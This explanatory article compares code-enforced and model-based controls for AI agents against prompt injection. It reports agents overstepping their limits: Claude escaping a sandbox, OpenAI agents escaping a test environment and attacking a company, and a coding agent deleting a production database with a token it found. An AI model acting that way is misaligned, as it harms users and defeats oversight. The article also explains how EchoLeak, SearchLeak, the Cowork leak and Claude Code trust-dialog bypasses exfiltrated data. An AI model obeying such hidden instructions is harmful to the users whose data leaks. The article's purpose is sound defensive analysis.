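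The researchers fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. After this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded against any of the five models they tested. The change further reduced usefulness, lowering GPT-5.5's completion rate from 73.2% to 66.0%.

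### The freedom each design removes

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that protect agents by limiting what they can do. In most of them, untrusted text can't lead the agent to take a harmful action the design doesn't already allow. CaMeL uses their code-then-execute design and adds tags.

| Design | Freedom it removes | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the model, which never reads the email |
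| Plan-then-execute | The model can't add actions once it starts reading | Change the contents of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and may give only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read emails, and the model that reads emails has no tools | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
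| Code-then-execute | The model can't change its program while it runs | Supply false data to the program |
| Context minimisation | The model no longer has the user's request when it writes its reply | Anything it could do before, because this design protects against malicious requests from the user |

The protection a design gives depends on which tools the model can still use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits in advance to only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A malicious file could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. They prefer to have a separate model read each file and return only a yes, a no or a category from a fixed list. A malicious file could then cause its own misfiling, but it couldn't affect what happens to any other file.

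## How do hard controls fail?

A hard control fails when its rule permits too much, when the code that enforces the rule has a bug, when some path bypasses the check, or when nobody can state the harm as a rule. The first three failures usually let the same attack through every time, but engineers can reproduce them, fix them and add tests to catch them if they return. They can't do this for a harm that can't be stated as a rule.

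| Failure | How it could affect the inbox assistant | Example from a product or paper |
|---|---|---|
| The rule permits too much | The domain check allows an all-staff mailing list that outside contractors also read | Files left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service |
| The code has a flaw | The check reads the first recipient's address and ignores the rest | Claude Code misread some commands and ran them without approval |
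| A path avoids the check | The calendar tool mails invitations without calling the send function | Claude Code ran a project's commands before the user had said the project was safe |
| No rule describes the harm | The assistant gives the employee a false summary | An agent pays the right person too much |

### The approved domain

In the earlier case of Claude Cowork, a malicious file contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file led Claude to use that key to upload a user's other files to the account. The egress control allowed the upload because it checked only where each request was going.

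Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could talk to. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function it offers. Anthropic's service runs the model but also stores files for anyone with a key. Similarly, a company that approves a file-sharing site so its assistant can download templates has also approved uploads to every account on that site.

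Anthropic fixed the leak by running a proxy (a program that relays traffic) inside the virtual machine. The proxy checks requests for the session's own credential and blocks headers that could make a server fetch data from elsewhere. It has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic says its model-based defences couldn't have helped here because there was nothing unusual to catch. That is convincing for the phishing exercise, in which an employee gave Claude the instructions, but less so for this leak. The document contained hidden instructions and a stranger's access key, which an injection detector should look for.

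### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

A similar weakness affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported an attack called EchoLeak, which began with an email from an outsider. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its reply could send confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) used public accounts of the attack to work out which safeguards had failed.

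| Safeguard | Kind | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Soft | It missed instructions worded like a request to a colleague |
| Link filter | Hard | It removed links in one format but not in another |
| List of sites that could supply images | Hard | It included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it |

The last failure closely resembles the Cowork leak. The employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, as the rule required, and the Teams service then passed the data on to the attacker's server.

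Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no attacks on customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked link format from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations, which may cause it to miss relevant information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

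Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. In July 2025, Microsoft said that when someone reports such a flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to block the whole class. Yet Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another leak from Copilot through an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search. The allowlist included all of Bing, and the image search would fetch an outside address on request.

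SearchLeak also relied on a timing error. Microsoft's software made images in Copilot's replies harmless only after a reply was complete, when the browser had already loaded them. The attack started only if the victim clicked a link. The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Varonis recommends making output safe before the browser displays it, and reviewing every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users.

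### Flaws in the enforcement code

A hard control can fail when its code applies a good rule wrongly. Claude Code runs some commands immediately and asks the user to approve others, so it must determine what each command will do. A vulnerability database entry, OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), records an error in this step that allowed an untrusted command to run without approval. A month later, OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) recorded a second error of the same type with a different command. Both errors had a severity of 8.7 out of 10.

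Commands are hard to check because one command can contain another. The domain check on the send function only compares two names, so an engineer is much more likely to get it right.

Anthropic warns against relying on custom components. In its products, the standard software for virtual machines and containers held up, but the code Anthropic wrote around it had flaws. Anthropic counts the Cowork proxy among those failures, but the proxy correctly applied a wrong rule. The two command errors are better examples of flawed code.

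A capable model may find a way around a restriction without help from an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked an outside company.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

When a programmer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. The answer depends on human judgement, but the code that makes the software wait for it is a hard control. Several flaws, which Anthropic has since fixed, let parts of a project take effect before the programmer answered.

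The most direct route used a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Claude Code read the project's settings before it asked the user whether to trust the project, so a hook in those settings ran at once. Someone who had downloaded a project only to review a colleague's changes could have run an attacker's code.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) published this flaw and two related ones. One let a project start outside tools without consent. The other let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's access key, to an attacker's server. Check Point, the security firm where both researchers work, says a stolen key could have given an attacker access to files shared by the user's whole team.

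Other researchers found more ways to bypass the same question. The table gives the month when Anthropic fixed each flaw or a database published it.

| Month | What a malicious project could do before the user agreed |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Run a command from its settings |
| October 2025 | Start outside tools |
| November 2025 | Run code through the settings of Yarn, a program that installs software packages |
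| January 2026 | Redirect traffic and capture the user's access key |
| March 2026 | Skip the trust question altogether |

The September, October and January dates come from BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patched remote code execution and API theft flaws in Claude Code*. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes the Yarn flaw, and OSV (2026) gives the date of the last flaw.

A bug in a check can also create a way around it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes the October flaw to an error in the trust dialog. GitLab explains that in the March flaw, a project's own settings could switch Claude Code into a permissive mode that skipped the dialog. That violated Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, because the project being checked could disable the dialog.

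Anthropic fixed all three flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu describe by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it reads or runs a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The March flaw suggests that this is hard to do consistently, since Claude Code was apparently still applying one project setting too early.

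A company's controls can also fail when data leaves from a system they don't cover. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. A hostile email led the agent to send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request came from the AI service's servers, so controls on the employee's browser and computer might not have detected it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

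### Repairing a hard control

Anthropic fixed the March flaw with version 2.1.53 of Claude Code. An engineer can confirm the fix by opening the same malicious test project in the previous version, where the trust question doesn't appear, and in the new version, where it does. One run of each is enough, whereas an attack that only occasionally gets past a soft control may take dozens of attempts to reproduce.

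| | Flaw in a hard control | Weakness in a soft control |
|---|---|---|
| How often the attack works | Usually every time until the repair | In some share of attempts |
| How engineers repair it | They change the rule or the code | They retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a classifier |
| How they check later versions | They rerun the test | They repeat a large sample |
| What may remain | Other routes around the rule | Other wordings of the attack |

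Reddy and Gujral recommend turning each discovered failure into a regression test. This works better for a hard control than for a model, because a hard control's behaviour changes only when someone changes the code, the rule or something they depend on. Retraining a model to resist one malicious email might make it more vulnerable to another.

An attack on a hard control may also depend on how a model responds. EchoLeak worked only if Copilot followed the instructions in the email, so the attack could fail on some attempts even though the Teams route was always open. But an engineer can test that route without Copilot by asking the Teams service to fetch an outside address.

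The main drawback of a consistent flaw is that it exposes every user of the affected version until they get the fix. Claude Code's fixes arrived through automatic updates, but people who update manually had to install them themselves. The company may also take a long time to notice an attack. Anthropic points out that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

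A regression test also covers only the failure that someone has already found. Five flaws in the trust question became known in seven months, and a test for the September hook would not have caught the Yarn flaw in November. A broader test could record every program that starts and every setting that takes effect before the user answers, then fail if any of them came from the project.

### An adaptive test of Progent

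Researchers have mostly tested hard controls for agents against fixed attacks, the method that made many soft controls look stronger than they were. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with an adaptive attack. Code enforces Progent's list of privileges, but a language model writes the list and can extend it after reading tool results. The attack tried to get that model to add a malicious action to the list by describing it as a routine, authorised step.

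The researchers used three of AgentDojo's simulated environments, with the first eight user tasks and all available malicious tasks in each. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the agent and also wrote the privileges. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
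| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and on average the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction made the agent itself less likely to follow it. They didn't try the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so the low figure could mean that Progent is strong or that the attack is weak. In office work, the small model ignored the injected instructions even without Progent, and the resulting zeros lower every average. Excluding those zeros, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

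The attack used a single handwritten template, so it was also much less persistent than the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against soft controls. Narisetty and colleagues did not test automated optimisation or an attack that uses only permitted tool calls. Progent's developers had reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests with a stronger model, which is at least consistent with the new results.

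Under the standard attack in this setup, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The study is not peer-reviewed, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. It is weak evidence that hard controls resist adaptive attackers, but it does show that one obvious attack on Progent's weakest part can fail.

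### Harms that no rule describes

Suppose the employee asks her assistant whether a supplier has accepted new contract terms. The supplier has refused, but a hostile email leads the assistant to report that the supplier agreed. The assistant sends nothing and opens only messages she may read, so it breaks no rule about tools or data. To catch the error, code would have to understand what the emails mean. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude preventing attacks that only change text. Ho gives the example of a business that hides text on its website to make an AI screening tool skip its audit.

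Harmful advice is similarly hard to block with fixed rules. A health chatbot might recommend a dose that is safe for one patient but dangerous for another. A rule that blocks the drug's name would also block good advice about it, and a rule about doses would need reliable facts about the patient.

A permitted payment can also be harmful. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet. The agent looks up the price online, where an attacker has planted an inflated one. CaMeL's payment rule for AgentDojo roughly requires that the user named the recipient and that the recipient may see the payment details. Joe meets both conditions, so the payment goes through.

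A spending limit would only partly solve this. If the bouquet cost $40, a limit of $100 would stop a payment of $1,000 but not one of $95. The rule could instead require a trusted source for the amount, but a price from an unfamiliar website would never qualify, so the user would have to confirm it. The existing rule is too strict for some requests. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the email.

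Xiang and colleagues point out that benchmark attacks usually try to trigger a specific tool call that has little to do with the user's task. A subtler attacker could change the amount of a payment the user wants to make. The near-zero attack rates for hard controls on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence that hard controls prevent this type of harm.

### Narrowing what a model decides

Xiang and colleagues argue that some security decisions need a learned model because they depend on meaning. Suppose an agent has to plot last week's sales, but the billing service replies that the address in the agent's plan has been retired, so the agent proposes a new one. Code can check the new address against a list, but if the address isn't listed, code can't easily tell whether it is the proper replacement or an unrelated source suggested by an attacker. Xiang and colleagues compare this to recognising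 a cat in a photograph. A programmer can define an edge as a difference between neighbouring pixels, but can't write a good definition of a cat in terms of pixels.

A judge that reads the attacker's text could be fooled by it, so they propose limiting what the judge sees and what it decides. One version works as follows:

1. The agent states each instruction it intends to follow.
2. Code compares the wording with the user's request and with any outside text, to find where the instruction came from.
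3. If it came from outside text, code can refuse it or ask the user.
4. If asking every time would be too disruptive, a separate model can judge the instruction. It receives a structured record of the task and the proposed change, but not the original web page or email.

They also suggest having a model write a check that ordinary code then applies. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check could accept only a number from the revenue cell of the results table. An instruction hidden in a paragraph would have no effect on the answer, though a false number in the cell would still pass.

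Xiang and colleagues offer this as a research direction and report no tests of it. They accept that it can't provide a formal guarantee, and aim to make simple attacks fail and successful ones require a lot of effort. The judge is still a soft control, because one wrong verdict could approve a harmful change. Its record may also contain words an attacker chose, such as the name of a software package, and the comparison in the second step could miss an instruction the agent has paraphrased. But a judge that answers one narrow question is easier to test than an agent that must resist malicious text in any task.

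Even a perfect model probably wouldn't settle every case. If an employee asks for a summary of her urgent emails, only she can say whether "urgent" means emails with a deadline within a day or emails she has labeled herself.

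## How do practitioners choose between soft and hard controls?

Practitioners usually choose a hard control when they can state the rule exactly, the harm would be permanent, an attacker can keep trying, and the rule would block little useful work. They rely on a soft control when the decision depends on meaning, or when a mistake is easy to reverse. For the many actions that fall in between, the common compromise is for code to hold the action until a person approves it. This approval step works only if the person gets few enough requests to read them properly.

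### Four questions about each action

A company can enforce "no mail to outside addresses" with code that compares domain names, but nobody can write code for "no misleading summaries". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent that processes invoices tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent to the task it was given and sending any new commitment to a person for approval. The company then needs code that recognises an approved invoice, which is much easier to write than code that recognises a contract.

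Whether the harm can be undone matters just as much. If the inbox assistant files an email in the wrong folder, the employee can move it back, but if it sends the project messages to an outsider, she can't retrieve them. OpenAI suggests looking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For an assistant that only drafts replies, this may be a bad draft. But OpenAI warns that approving each message doesn't stop a leak through another tool.

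The remaining questions are how many attempts an attacker gets and how much useful work a fixed limit would block. A rough calculation can weigh them against each other. If an assistant receives $N$ malicious emails a year, a soft control misses a share $p$ of them, and each success costs $L$, then

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times p \times L$$

With 200 malicious emails a year and a 1% miss rate, the company should expect two successful attacks a year. The expected loss is $100 if each one costs $50 to put right, but $200,000 if each one leaks a secret worth $100,000. If the hard control blocks ten legitimate messages a day and the employee spends two minutes sending each one by hand, that takes about 83 hours over 250 working days. This is far too much time to spend to save $100, but worthwhile to save $200,000. The miss rate, $p$, is the weak point in the calculation because an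 attacker who adapts can raise it.

A strict limit can also weaken security. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can lead people to use tools that their company governs less closely. An employee who can't email customers through the company's assistant might paste the same confidential messages into a personal chatbot account.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional hard control. Users who turn it on lose several features, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for organisations, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

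The setting limits or turns off live web access, images in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services, file downloads, and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code. ChatGPT can still browse, but only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. With live access, a hidden instruction could lead ChatGPT to open an address on the attacker's site with a password at the end of it, and the attacker could then read the password in the server's log. Stored copies prevent this because no request leaves OpenAI's network.

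Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection itself. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain hidden instructions that can make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't rule out data leaks either. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI as saying that risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. Because some companies can't work without apps, administrators can choose which apps stay available and which actions within each app, but data could leak through any app they leave on.

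OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and aims it at people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Applying the four questions leads to much the same conclusion. These people attract persistent attackers, and if their secrets leak, the leak can't be undone. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday would lose live search and gain very little security.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI comes close to conceding this when it says that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and it now labels such features "Elevated Risk". The default settings do have other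 protections, including sandboxing and measures against leaks through web addresses. Willison's inference is sound if "robust" means something close to a guarantee, but the existence of a stricter mode doesn't show how often an attack on the default settings would work.

Willison also argues that sending data out is by far the easiest capability to restrict without making a system much less useful. That seems optimistic for ChatGPT, whose Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes its agent and research features useful, according to The Next Web.

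### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Tests of hard controls usually measure how many tasks an agent completes, and hard controls tend to reduce that number. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these tests leave out a benefit, which is that the agent needs human approval less often. Many agents ask a person before any consequential action, such as sending data or changing a file, but an agent with information-flow control has to ask only when an action would break a rule.

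They measure this in two ways. One is the total number of approvals an agent needs across all the tasks it completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with no more than $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR stands for task completion rate. With $k = 0$ the agent works alone, and with no limit on $k$ a person is always available to approve an action. According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier tests overstated how much protection lowers TCR because they compared protected agents at $k = 0$ with ordinary agents that had no limit on $k$.

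The researchers also built a new agent, Prudentia, on FIDES, the system that hides untrusted text from the model that chooses actions. The table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
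| The same agent with data labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because its model is given the rules. FIDES does not give its planner the rules it enforces, so the planner may open untrusted text unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. Prudentia's planner has to give a reason for opening the text and list what it will do afterwards.

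It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to carry out ten jobs listed in a client's email. Once the assistant has read the email, each job would normally need its own approval. If the employee confirms that the email is trustworthy, all ten can go ahead after that one decision. But if she overlooks a malicious item in the list, the assistant may carry it out without asking again.

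With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. The approval count covers only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often, but a difference of 2.5 percentage points in completion rate is far too small to explain why Prudentia needed almost 50% fewer approvals.

The largest improvement came on WASP, a set of tests in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading anything an attacker had written.

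These results assume that a person approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one. They also matter less for a product that acts without asking, because it has no approvals to save. For products that do ask, the measure gives a company a good reason to accept a hard control that would otherwise look too restrictive.

### How well people and automated checks review actions

Anthropic found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 93% of the commands were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. It is more worrying that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a problem that appeared within weeks of launch.

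Experienced users let the agent run without individual approvals about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. Anthropic sees this as a natural way to work with agents, though it depends on the user noticing when something has gone wrong. Noticing problems becomes harder as the agent writes longer commands, and harder still when several agents run at once.

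Claude Code's sandbox, a hard control, limits the damage from commands that run inside it and leaves the programmer with fewer decisions to make. It cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, so a programmer who used to see 100 a day would see 16, and could spend about six times as long on each in the same total time.

Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent proposed 10,000 commands, 20 of them overeager, the check would stop about 17 of the overeager ones, miss about three, and block about 40 harmless ones. The user would see about 57 interruptions instead of 10,000, although about 70% of them would be false alarms.

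That may well be better than a tired person would do, but Anthropic hasn't published the share of overeager actions that people catch, so nobody can compare the two directly. The 83% also doesn't measure how well the check resists an attacker who searches for commands it will miss. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

A company can make human review more useful by showing the reviewer more specific information. OpenAI recommends showing the name of the service, the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination. An employee who sees "Send project-plan.pdf to sam@attacker.example?" has a fair chance of noticing a problem that she could not see in "Allow access to Mail?"

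### Where the published guidance differs

The large companies agree on much more than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mainly about how much a model may decide. The strictest wording comes from two writers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their rule as "The model is never the control". They want the software to refuse every tool call that no rule permits, and an agent to retrieve only the records that its user could open through the normal application. They also want a person to approve any high-impact action, however confident the system is.

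Their own recommendations are less strict than the rule. They include filters, often using learned models, that find and redact personal information, and they let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. The rule makes more sense as a claim about high-impact actions, where a model's judgement should never be the only protection. OpenAI says nearly the same about "advisory checks", such as a second model that reviews a proposed action.

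Anthropic gives the model a larger role than the SANS and AWS rule does. It advises companies to contain the agent first and then steer its behaviour, so that the two kinds of defence overlap. Where no boundary is available, it expects the model's own defences to compensate, and it designed auto mode for such cases. A company strictly following the SANS and AWS rule would instead have to refuse the action or ask a person.

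Microsoft and Google both recommend combining soft and hard controls. Microsoft tells developers to expect some injections to succeed, and to give an agent each privilege only while it needs it. Google Cloud puts fixed policies in a first layer and reasoning-based defences in a second. Díaz and colleagues add that an agent should have clearly defined human controllers and that people should be able to observe its plans as well as its actions. Neither company specifies which control should decide a particular case.

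Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It builds on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak secrets to anyone who gets text in front of it. Removing any one of them breaks the attack. Meta broadens the third item to cover any change the agent can make, so its rule is that an agent may do no more than two of the following in one session:

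- process untrusted input
- use sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or require a person's approval before sending to anyone other than trusted recipients. Either of the first two restrictions would make the assistant useless for summarising an employee's inbox. The third leaves it useful and closely resembles the domain check on the send function.

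Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false information in a reply or mistakes by the agent, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. It is also researching whether a model could supervise an agent that needs all three capabilities, which would put a soft control where the rule now requires something reliable.

| Source | Main principle | What the model may decide | When a person decides |
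|---|---|---|---|
| SANS and AWS writers, in Help Net Security | Refuse any tool call that no rule permits | Low-impact matters only | Before every high-impact action |
| Anthropic | Contain the agent, then steer the model | More where no boundary is available | When the user is able to judge the action |
| Microsoft | Expect some attacks to succeed, and combine both kinds of control | Whether text looks like an attack | Before risky actions |
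| Google Cloud | Enforce fixed policies first, then add reasoning-based defences | Cases that the policies don't settle | When a policy calls for confirmation |
| Meta | Allow no more than two dangerous capabilities at once | Anything within those two | When an agent needs all three |

In an SC Media article, the security company Sophos describes a gap between this advice and practice. It says that most agent sandboxes are off by default and that no mainstream coding agent has adopted a design like CaMeL. Sophos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such a gap, but anyone can check a sandbox's default setting.

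### A study of return on control

A company with a limited budget might want to know which control prevents the most loss for the money. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025) tried to work this out for a system that answers questions using a store of documents, which contained 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked the system with Garak, an automated testing tool, first without protection and then with each of three controls.

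From $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, they estimated the probability of a successful attack as

$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

which never gives zero, even when every attack fails. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each type of attack, in which a success cost a random amount from an assumed range. For a leak of personal data the range was $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 as the most likely value. The return on control is the fall in expected loss divided by the cost of the control:

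$$\text{RoC} = \frac{\text{expected loss without it} - \text{expected loss with it}}{\text{cost of the control}}$$

| Control | Total expected loss | Return on control | Part due to fewer leaks of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | – | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | 9.83 | 5.94 |
| Redaction of names and other personal details | $134,425 | 5.97 | 5.89 |
| Output guardrails | $312,256 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

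The table's ranking of access control as by far the best investment depends on several choices the researchers made. They simulated access control by making the personal data unavailable to the system, so no attack could extract it, and the fall in leaks from 50 out of 50 to none was certain before the test began. A real access rule has to let authorised people in, and it can fail if someone writes it badly or grants an account too much access. The study didn't measure how many legitimate questions the system could still answer.

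The last column also shows that access control and redaction did almost equally well against leaks. Almost all of access control's advantage comes from two kinds of prompt injection, one of which fell from 500 successes in 500 attempts to none. It isn't clear why removing names from a document store would make a model stop following malicious prompts. Moulton and colleagues say in one place that only retrieval changed, but in another that the control denies or rewrites requests before they reach the model. If the system blocked the attacks before they reached the model, it might have blocked ordinary questions too.

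The result also depends on the assumption that every control costs $30,000, which was made so that only the effect on losses would differ. If redaction cost $30,000 but access control cost more than about $49,000, redaction would have the higher return. A company with an old document store and untidy permissions could easily spend more than that on access control.

The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it failed all 500 prompt injection tests without protection. A stronger model would fail fewer tests on its own, leaving less for each control to prevent. The researchers also ran each group of attacks only once per control, and they tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in a single configuration, which checked replies only after the model had written them.

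The study also doesn't cleanly separate hard controls from soft ones. The guardrails, which it describes as rule-based, did worst. Redaction did well, but it has to recognise names in text, usually with a learned model. The results support the narrower claim that keeping sensitive data away from a model works better than trying to catch it in the output. The ratio of 9.83 to 0.05 is little help in predicting what another company would save.

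### The deleted production database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

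They agree on the main facts. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Crane, it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The request deleted the live data in nine seconds, along with the backups that PocketOS could see. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

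Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote his post, so the outcome was better than the post suggests. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies say the data is back.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, where the agent lists the safety rules it broke. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, because the model writes it afterwards and could write a false one just as fluently. But the confession does quote one of the rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The request to Railway wasn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, although its purpose did.

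Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He says that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he admits that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. They may both be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab describes limit access to one workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted a limit on the type of operation. A token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the database there.

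| Control | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the agent's prompt | No, since the agent had them and deleted the data anyway |
| A sandbox that hid the token file | Yes, unless the agent found another token |
| A token that could only manage domains | Yes, but Railway may not have offered one |
| A confirmation that only a person could complete | Yes, if the person read it |
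| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes, because PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Mostly, apart from changes since the last backup |

The delay would have been the most dependable control, because it doesn't rely on anyone choosing the right token or reading a warning. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but a request sent straight to its API took effect at once. Anderson's reference monitor is meant to rule out this kind of bypass, since its check has to apply to every route. Abdelwahab says the delay now covers both routes.

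The case also shows a limit of the Rule of Two, which is that an agent can do serious damage with only two of the three capabilities. Neither account mentions any hostile text, so the agent was using sensitive systems and making changes without processing untrusted input. Meta's rule allows that combination, and one of its examples is a coding agent with access to live systems. A company that follows the rule still needs to ask whether it could undo the agent's worst mistake.

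### Controls for the inbox assistant

The design below replaces the inbox assistant's ban on emailing outsiders with an approval, and uses fixed limits where they cost the employee little.

| Action | Hard control | Soft control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | The assistant can open only the employee's own mail, and software outside the sandbox holds the access key | A detector flags likely injections | The assistant has to read mail from strangers, and no exact rule identifies every hostile one |
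| Summarise mail | The model that reads the mail has no tools | Training against injection, with a link from each claim to its source | No rule can identify a false summary, but the employee can check an important claim |
| Email a colleague | Code checks every recipient's domain and whether each recipient may read the data | A second model can hold a suspicious message but can't release one | Asking every time would tire the employee, and the remaining risk is a misleading message |
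| Email an outsider | Code refuses project material and holds everything else until the employee approves the address, text and attachments | A detector highlights unusual content | She can't recall the message, but a complete ban would block real work |
| Send a calendar invitation | The same checks as for email | The same second model | An invitation can carry data out just as an email can |
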